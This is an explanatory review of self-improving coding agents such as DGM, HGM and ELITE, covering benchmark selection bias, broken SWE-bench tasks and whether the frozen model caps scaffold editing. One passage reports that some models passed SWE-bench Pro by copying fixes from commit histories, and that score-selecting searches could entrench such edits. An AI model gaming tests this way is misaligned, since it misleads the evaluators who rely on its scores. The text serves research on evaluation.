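Ren and colleagues compared HGM with ELITE by running three DeepSeek searches with each system. HGM's final agents solved 52, 53 and 54 of the 60 Pro tasks, and ELITE's solved 52, 51 and 51. Four of the 20 ways to split those six scores into two groups of three produce a gap at least this large in either direction, so chance would produce such a result about one time in five. HGM also used those 60 tasks to guide its search. Ren and colleagues retested the finished agents, which removes the benefit of a lucky attempt but not of an edit that happens to suit those tasks.

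ELITE's lead is more secure on the two benchmarks that no search had used. All three of its runs beat all six archive runs on both benchmarks, and three runs would take the top three of nine places by chance only one time in 84. This accounts for variation between searches, but the lead could still differ on another set of tasks.

Live-SWE-agent's gain is harder to classify. With each of the four 2025 models, the gain is between 1.0 and 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant on its own. The average over the four is significant if we treat the runs as independent. In the 2026 SWE-Doctor tests on Verified tasks, Live-SWE-agent was 1.9 points behind on average, which is within the noise. But the 2025 and 2026 averages differ by nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

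### What retesting can and cannot fix

The DGM retests its leading versions on another 140 tasks. Zhang and colleagues set the 40% threshold for retesting after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were. The retest removes much of the bias but not all, because the final score still includes the first 60 tasks. Suppose a version with a true rate of 45% happens to score 55% on those 60. Its expected score on all 200 is (60 × 55% + 140 × 45%) / 200 = 48%, so the error falls from 10 points to 3. Reporting only the score on the 140 new tasks would remove the error from the first selection.

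The Polyglot run shows how large the effect can be. The best agent solved 19 of the 50 tasks in the search set (38%) and 69 of all 225. If its results on the search set were the same both times, it solved 50 of the other 175 tasks (29%), a drop of 9 points. By the same arithmetic, the starting agent scored 14% on both parts, with no drop because it had not been selected for its score. The gain was about 24 points on the search tasks and 14 on the rest. Some of that difference may be real specialisation, since each edit was based on a diagnosis of the agents' failures on the search tasks.

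Repeating the whole search measures a different kind of luck, whether the agent happened to come up with good ideas. It does not remove the best-of-many bias, because the score from each repetition is still that of its best agent on the same tasks, so the scores from the three DGM runs on Polyglot could agree closely and all be too high.

A cleaner method is to choose the agent on one set of tasks and report its score on another. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* selects the version that solves the most tasks in a "steering" set, taking the earliest if there is a tie, and reports its score on tasks that were not used in the search. ELITE doesn't use scores at all. Its final agent is the last one accepted, so its reported score isn't inflated by picking the highest scorer.

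### Sixty tasks from two projects

All of these tests assume that the tasks are a fair sample of programming work, but the DGM's SWE-bench tasks are a narrow sample. The first 10 all come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Zhang and colleagues took the 50 from a published subset meant to represent the full benchmark. The larger set of 200 adds tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, but more than 60% of its tasks come from Django.

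Tasks from one project share a test runner, a folder layout and a coding style, so an edit that helps with one of them often helps with many. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per project and ρ is the correlation between results within a project. With 50 tasks, 25 per project, and a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 50 / 3.4, or about 15. For a claim about software in general, the standard error for a resolve rate of 50% therefore nearly doubles, from 7 percentage points to 13. A claim about which agent is better at Django and Sphinx is not affected.

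ELITE's 60 Pro tasks are more varied and come from 11 projects in several languages, although 15 are from the email program Tutanota and 9 from the web browser qutebrowser. Liu and colleagues, who built the Mendel Gödel Machine, asked ChatGPT to choose a different 60 that were "representative" and covered six languages. Two papers can therefore both report a score on "60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro" but have used different tasks.

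### Broken tasks and false ceilings

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it described the set as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had probably seen the problems during training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to a summary on the blog Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected correct solutions.

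That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. If no agent could pass any of them, the maximum score would be about 84%. An agent whose score levels off just below 84% may have run out of valid tasks rather than useful edits. The two Synergy curves that slowed down on this benchmark ended at 82.6% and 83.0%. Some faulty tasks are passable, so 84% is not a hard limit, but it is a reason to doubt that those curves show the agent's own ceiling. SICA and the DGM finished around 50%, too far below 84% for faulty tasks to be the main limit on their scores.

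Faulty tasks also shrink the differences between agents. If a share f of the tasks is impossible, every score is multiplied by 1 − f, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.4 when f is 16%. Contamination distorts comparisons within one run much less than comparisons between systems that use different models. Within a run the model is frozen, so every version of the agent has access to whatever the model remembers, and this mostly raises the starting score.

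SWE-bench Pro was the recommended replacement for only a few months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken, which would be about 220 of the 731 public ones. According to the news site NeuronFeed, AI agents with access to each task's code looked for faults, and five experienced engineers then reviewed each flagged task. The engineers found more faults than the agents did, judging that 9.4% of tasks had tests that checked too little, while the agents flagged only 4.1% for this.

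The "broken" tasks can't all be impossible, because that would cap scores at 70%. NeuronFeed reports that the best models reached 80.3%, and the finished HGM agents averaged 88.3% on the 60 tasks used to compare them with ELITE. Tests that are too strict reject correct patches, which can make an agent appear to plateau, while tests that check too little accept wrong patches, which can make it appear to improve.

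Models can also pass without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. This is a particular hazard for a search that selects on scores, because it would keep and build on an edit that raised the agent's score by making it better at reading old and new commits. Nobody has reported this in the DGM or HGM runs, but a rising curve alone could not rule it out.

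ELITE's curve is more likely to be distorted by a false ceiling from broken tasks. In the DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted child left 11 of the 60 Pro tasks unsolved, and the final agent left 8. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a set of 60 would contain about 18 broken tasks, and agents are more likely to fail those than the sound ones, so most of the last 8 could be broken. If so, the lineage slowed partly because few valid tasks were left to solve, and an archive-based search would have slowed at about the same score.

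## Does the frozen language model set the limit?

Broken tasks can cap an agent's score whichever model it uses, and the model may impose a lower cap. Self-editing changes only the scaffold, and a scaffold can only draw out abilities the model already has. If that is right, scaffold editing should plateau at a level set by the model, whether it follows one lineage or uses an archive. Zhang and colleagues accept a version of this argument and call the DGM "inherently limited" by its underlying model.

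### What a fixed model leaves open

Let M(θ) be the highest score that any scaffold could get from model θ on a given benchmark, with a given budget per task. The score of version t is then

p(θ, Σₜ) = M(θ) − gₜ

where gₜ is the part of the model's ability that version t fails to use. Editing can shrink gₜ but cannot change M. Some such M must exist, so the argument is true as far as it goes. It only becomes interesting if searches get close to M, and if M is not far above what a simple scaffold already reaches.

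M also depends on the budget. If a model fixes a certain bug on a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of solving the task at least once. A scaffold that makes ten attempts and can pick out the right patch therefore solves most such tasks, although the model alone usually fails them. More attempts don't help when the model's chance is zero. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) similarly distinguishes between failures that vary from one attempt to the next and systematic failures, in which the model keeps returning the same partial patch.

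A scaffold can also contain ordinary programs, such as a calculator that multiplies more reliably than the model. But the model has to write or call them, so its skill with tools still partly limits the agent. Live-SWE-agent's toolmaking prompt, which helped several stronger models in 2025, cut GPT-5-Nano's score from 44% to 14%.

### An agent that scored below its own model

SICA's second run is the clearest case of scaffold editing that produced almost no improvement. Robeyns and colleagues replaced the coding tests with AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The starting agent again ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a reasoning sub-agent that used o3-mini.

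On its own, at high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, an average of 83%. The whole agent averaged 76%. Over the following rounds it added components including a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and an independent verifier, but its average barely changed.

In many logged attempts, the main agent simply passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent, leaving the rest of the system unused. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some additions to the scaffold hurt performance. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in one long chain of thought, and a scaffold that inserts its own crude reasoning steps may interrupt that chain. The researchers conclude that purely scaffold-based systems seem limited in what they can achieve.

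The run only partly supports that conclusion. A scaffold has less room to help when the model is already strong, and o3-mini's 83% left much less room than SICA's 17% on SWE-bench. But SICA's 76% was below what o3-mini scored alone, so the lineage stalled before it reached the model's limit. SICA was free to write a scaffold that sent every question to o3-mini at high effort and returned its answer unchanged, which should have scored about 83%.

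### Fifty-two tasks and a strict gate

Sengupta, who works at JPMorgan Chase, designed a system that accepts an edit to its scaffold only if the edit passes a statistical test. Testing a long series of edits has a known problem: at the usual 5% level, about one useless edit in twenty passes by luck. The gate therefore divides a total error allowance δ₀ over the whole series, and the k-th confirmation gets

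δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 · k · log²(k + 1))

With a total allowance of 5%, the first confirmation gets 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many edits the agent proposes.

To test an edit, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and averages the differences in score. It then calculates a lower limit on the true gain that stays valid however often it checks the results, which is what "anytime-valid" in the title means. It subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifted the distribution of scores and accepts the edit if the result is above a set tolerance, which may be slightly negative.

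Few edits could pass such a test on a small benchmark. With 52 tasks and an error allowance of 3.1%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, puts the lower limit about 37 points below the measured gain. A limit that has to hold at every check is even lower. The gate accepted no edits in the one run that used it. A round with the gate also took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for everything else combined, so Sengupta left the gate out of the main experiment.

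That experiment tested eight other mechanisms around a frozen model. One learns which of several short strategy instructions to add to the prompt. Another searches for a repair by trying one-line edits. A third has the model write tests from the text of the issue, keeps the ones that fail on the unrepaired code, and lets the agent run them as it works. The 52 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, with 27 from the plotting library Matplotlib, 24 from Django and one from the web framework Flask. The agent had a budget of ten steps.

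| Frozen model | Tasks solved, mechanisms off | Mechanisms on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 28 | 34 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |

The main comparison covers the first four models. Sengupta also ran a fifth, GLM 5.2, whose "off" score already includes the extra strategy instructions.

Replacing Gemma with GPT-5.5 added 10 solved tasks with the mechanisms off and 12 with them on, while the mechanisms added between 1 and 6. Sengupta concludes that the base model's capability is the dominant effect and sets the ceiling. Ten tasks, mostly from Matplotlib, went unsolved in every configuration tried with GPT-5.5.

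The gain from the mechanisms is uncertain. A control run of GPT-5.5 with the strategy instructions but none of the mechanisms solved 29 tasks. By that comparison, the mechanisms account for 5 of the 6 extra tasks. But Sengupta points out that the run in which the gate accepted nothing was another run of the control, and it solved 36. If luck produced the difference between 29 and 36, it had a larger effect than all the mechanisms combined. Extra attempts may also have helped, because the system is designed to keep the best patch it finds while testing an edit, even when it rejects the edit.

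A swing of 7 tasks also affects the comparison between models. The 10-task gap between Gemma and GPT-5.5 is probably real, but Qwen, GLM and GPT-5.4-mini are within one task of each other.

The ten-step budget may have caused part of the ceiling. GPT-5.4-mini solved 25 of the 52 tasks, or 48%. In the *SWE-Doctor* tests, plain mini-SWE-agent, which allows 250 steps by default, resolved 67.4% of 436 Verified tasks with the same model. The task sets differ, but this 19-point gap is as large as the one between Gemma and GPT-5.5. The study therefore shows that model choice matters a good deal within one tightly constrained scaffold, but with the gate switched off, it hardly tests how far self-editing could go.

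### One scaffold on three models

The DGM's results show how much a scaffold can change while the model stays the same. After the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhang and colleagues tested the starting agent and the best evolved agent with two other models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model solving the tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
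| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of tasks with the original scaffold and three times as many with the evolved one, which had not been tuned for that model. The 19% score was therefore far below the model's limit.

Three different models initially scored within 4 points of one another, which suggests that the starting agent's poor tools held them all at about the same level. After edits to the scaffold improved those tools, the models ended 26.5 points apart.

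Most of the room for improvement came from that low start. Anthropic's two-tool agent had reached 49% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an ordinary good scaffold would have covered nearly all of the DGM's 30-point gain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the nearest comparison is plain mini-SWE-agent, which scored 46% on 50 tasks in tests by Xia and colleagues. By that measure, 27 of the 40.5 points gained only brought the agent up to the plain agent's level, and 13.5 went beyond it. The gain beyond that level is probably smaller than 13.5 points, since the plain agent did unusually badly on those 50 tasks with other models.

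The o3-mini result may mean that the model was close to its limit at 33%, or that a scaffold developed around Claude suits it badly. The second explanation fits the HarnessFix experiments, where models gained less from a scaffold repaired for another model than from one repaired for them. SIFT also later scored higher than the DGM on Polyglot with o3-mini solving the tasks, which is another reason to doubt that the DGM found the model's limit.

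### Evolved agents against plain ones

If the model sets the limit, a long search and a good hand-built scaffold should reach about the same score. Few groups have run both on the same model and tasks, so the table combines scores from separate experiments on SWE-bench Verified.

| Frozen model | Plain scaffold | Scaffold after a search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (Anthropic's two tools, 500 tasks) | 50.0% (DGM, 200 tasks) | 1 |
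| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% (mini-SWE-agent, 50 tasks) | 59.5% (DGM, 200 tasks) | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% (mini-SWE-agent, 500 tasks) | 61.4% (HGM, 500 tasks) | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% (mini-SWE-agent, 500 tasks) | 71.0% (GEA, probably 500 tasks) | 0.4 |

In three of the four rows, an archive-based search finished within 2 points of a scaffold that nobody had evolved. The exception comes from the small 50-task sample. The searches started from different agents, used different rules and cost very different amounts, yet they scored about as well as a competent engineer's scaffold with the same model. This agreement is the best evidence that the model determines the score that scaffold editing reaches.

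The plain score is not the limit, though. Live-SWE-agent reached 75.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, above both figures in the last row. On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE improved on plain mini-SWE-agent by about 12 points, and the hand-built debugging workflow from *SWE-Doctor* improved on it by about 9. Plain scaffolds leave more of the model's ability unused on Pro than on Verified, perhaps because the tasks are longer and give an agent more chances to go wrong.

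### The final level and the distance from it

The argument claims both that the model sets the highest performance self-editing can reach and that an agent has reached this limit once its performance curve flattens. These claims need separate evidence. The second is often false, because the search method affects how close an agent gets to the limit and how soon.

The DGM's control runs are the strongest evidence against the second claim. All of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the run in which the starting agent made every edit plateaued early and ended at 39.0%. The full system reached 50.0% with the same model, so 39.0% cannot be the model's limit.

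In the ELITE experiments, Ren and colleagues ran three search methods on two models from the same starting scaffold, so the effects of model and search method can be compared directly. The table shows, in points, the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus and the gap between the best and worst method on the same model.

| Benchmark | Between models, before any search | Between models, after a search | Between methods, same model |
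|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 26.7 | 36.7 to 40.0 | 2.7 to 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.0 | 9.3 to 16.6 | 2.7 to 10.0 |
| Polyglot | 14.0 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 6.6 to 11.3 |

On the Pro tasks, switching from Qwen to DeepSeek helped about ten times as much as changing the search method. The searches also widened the gap between the models, as the DGM's scaffold had done with its three models.

The results differed on the other two benchmarks, which no search had used. On Polyglot, the choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model. A search can approach a model's limit on the tasks that guide it and still leave much of the model's ability unused on other tasks. Some of these differences are noise, since each Verified and Polyglot score comes from 50 tasks and Ren and colleagues ran the DGM and HGM only once with Qwen.

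Even on Pro, it is hard to tell what any model's limit is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, averaged between 85.6% and 88.3% after the three kinds of search, slightly more than Opus 5.5's 83.3% with ELITE. If each model were at its own limit, Opus 5.5, the stronger model, should have finished well ahead. Broken tasks may have kept both near the same level, or Opus 5.5 may still have had room to improve when its run stopped.

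Some scaffold improvements also transfer between models. ELITE's scaffold transferred well from DeepSeek to Qwen, and its Qwen scaffold came first or second among the three methods on every benchmark when used with DeepSeek. A search on one model can therefore bring another model closer to its limit without raising that limit.

### Training the model with its scaffold

Raising M means changing the weights, and several groups that edit scaffolds propose doing so next. Robeyns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model in each round to use the tools the agent has just written, which might also stop a scaffold from disrupting a reasoning model. They add that changing the weights would make self-improvement riskier, and that human monitoring of the agent's reasoning and actions would no longer be a sufficient safeguard. Zhang and colleagues would let the agent rewrite its own training script,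 and Xia and colleagues would have the model practise making tools during training. Sengupta designed a step that trains a small add-on to the model on repairs that passed their tests, but has not run it. Training can raise SWE-bench scores. In 2026, *Socratic-SWE* used it to add 7.8 points to a small model's score. That model did not rewrite its scaffold, so we can't tell from its gain whether changing both together would beat changing one at a time.
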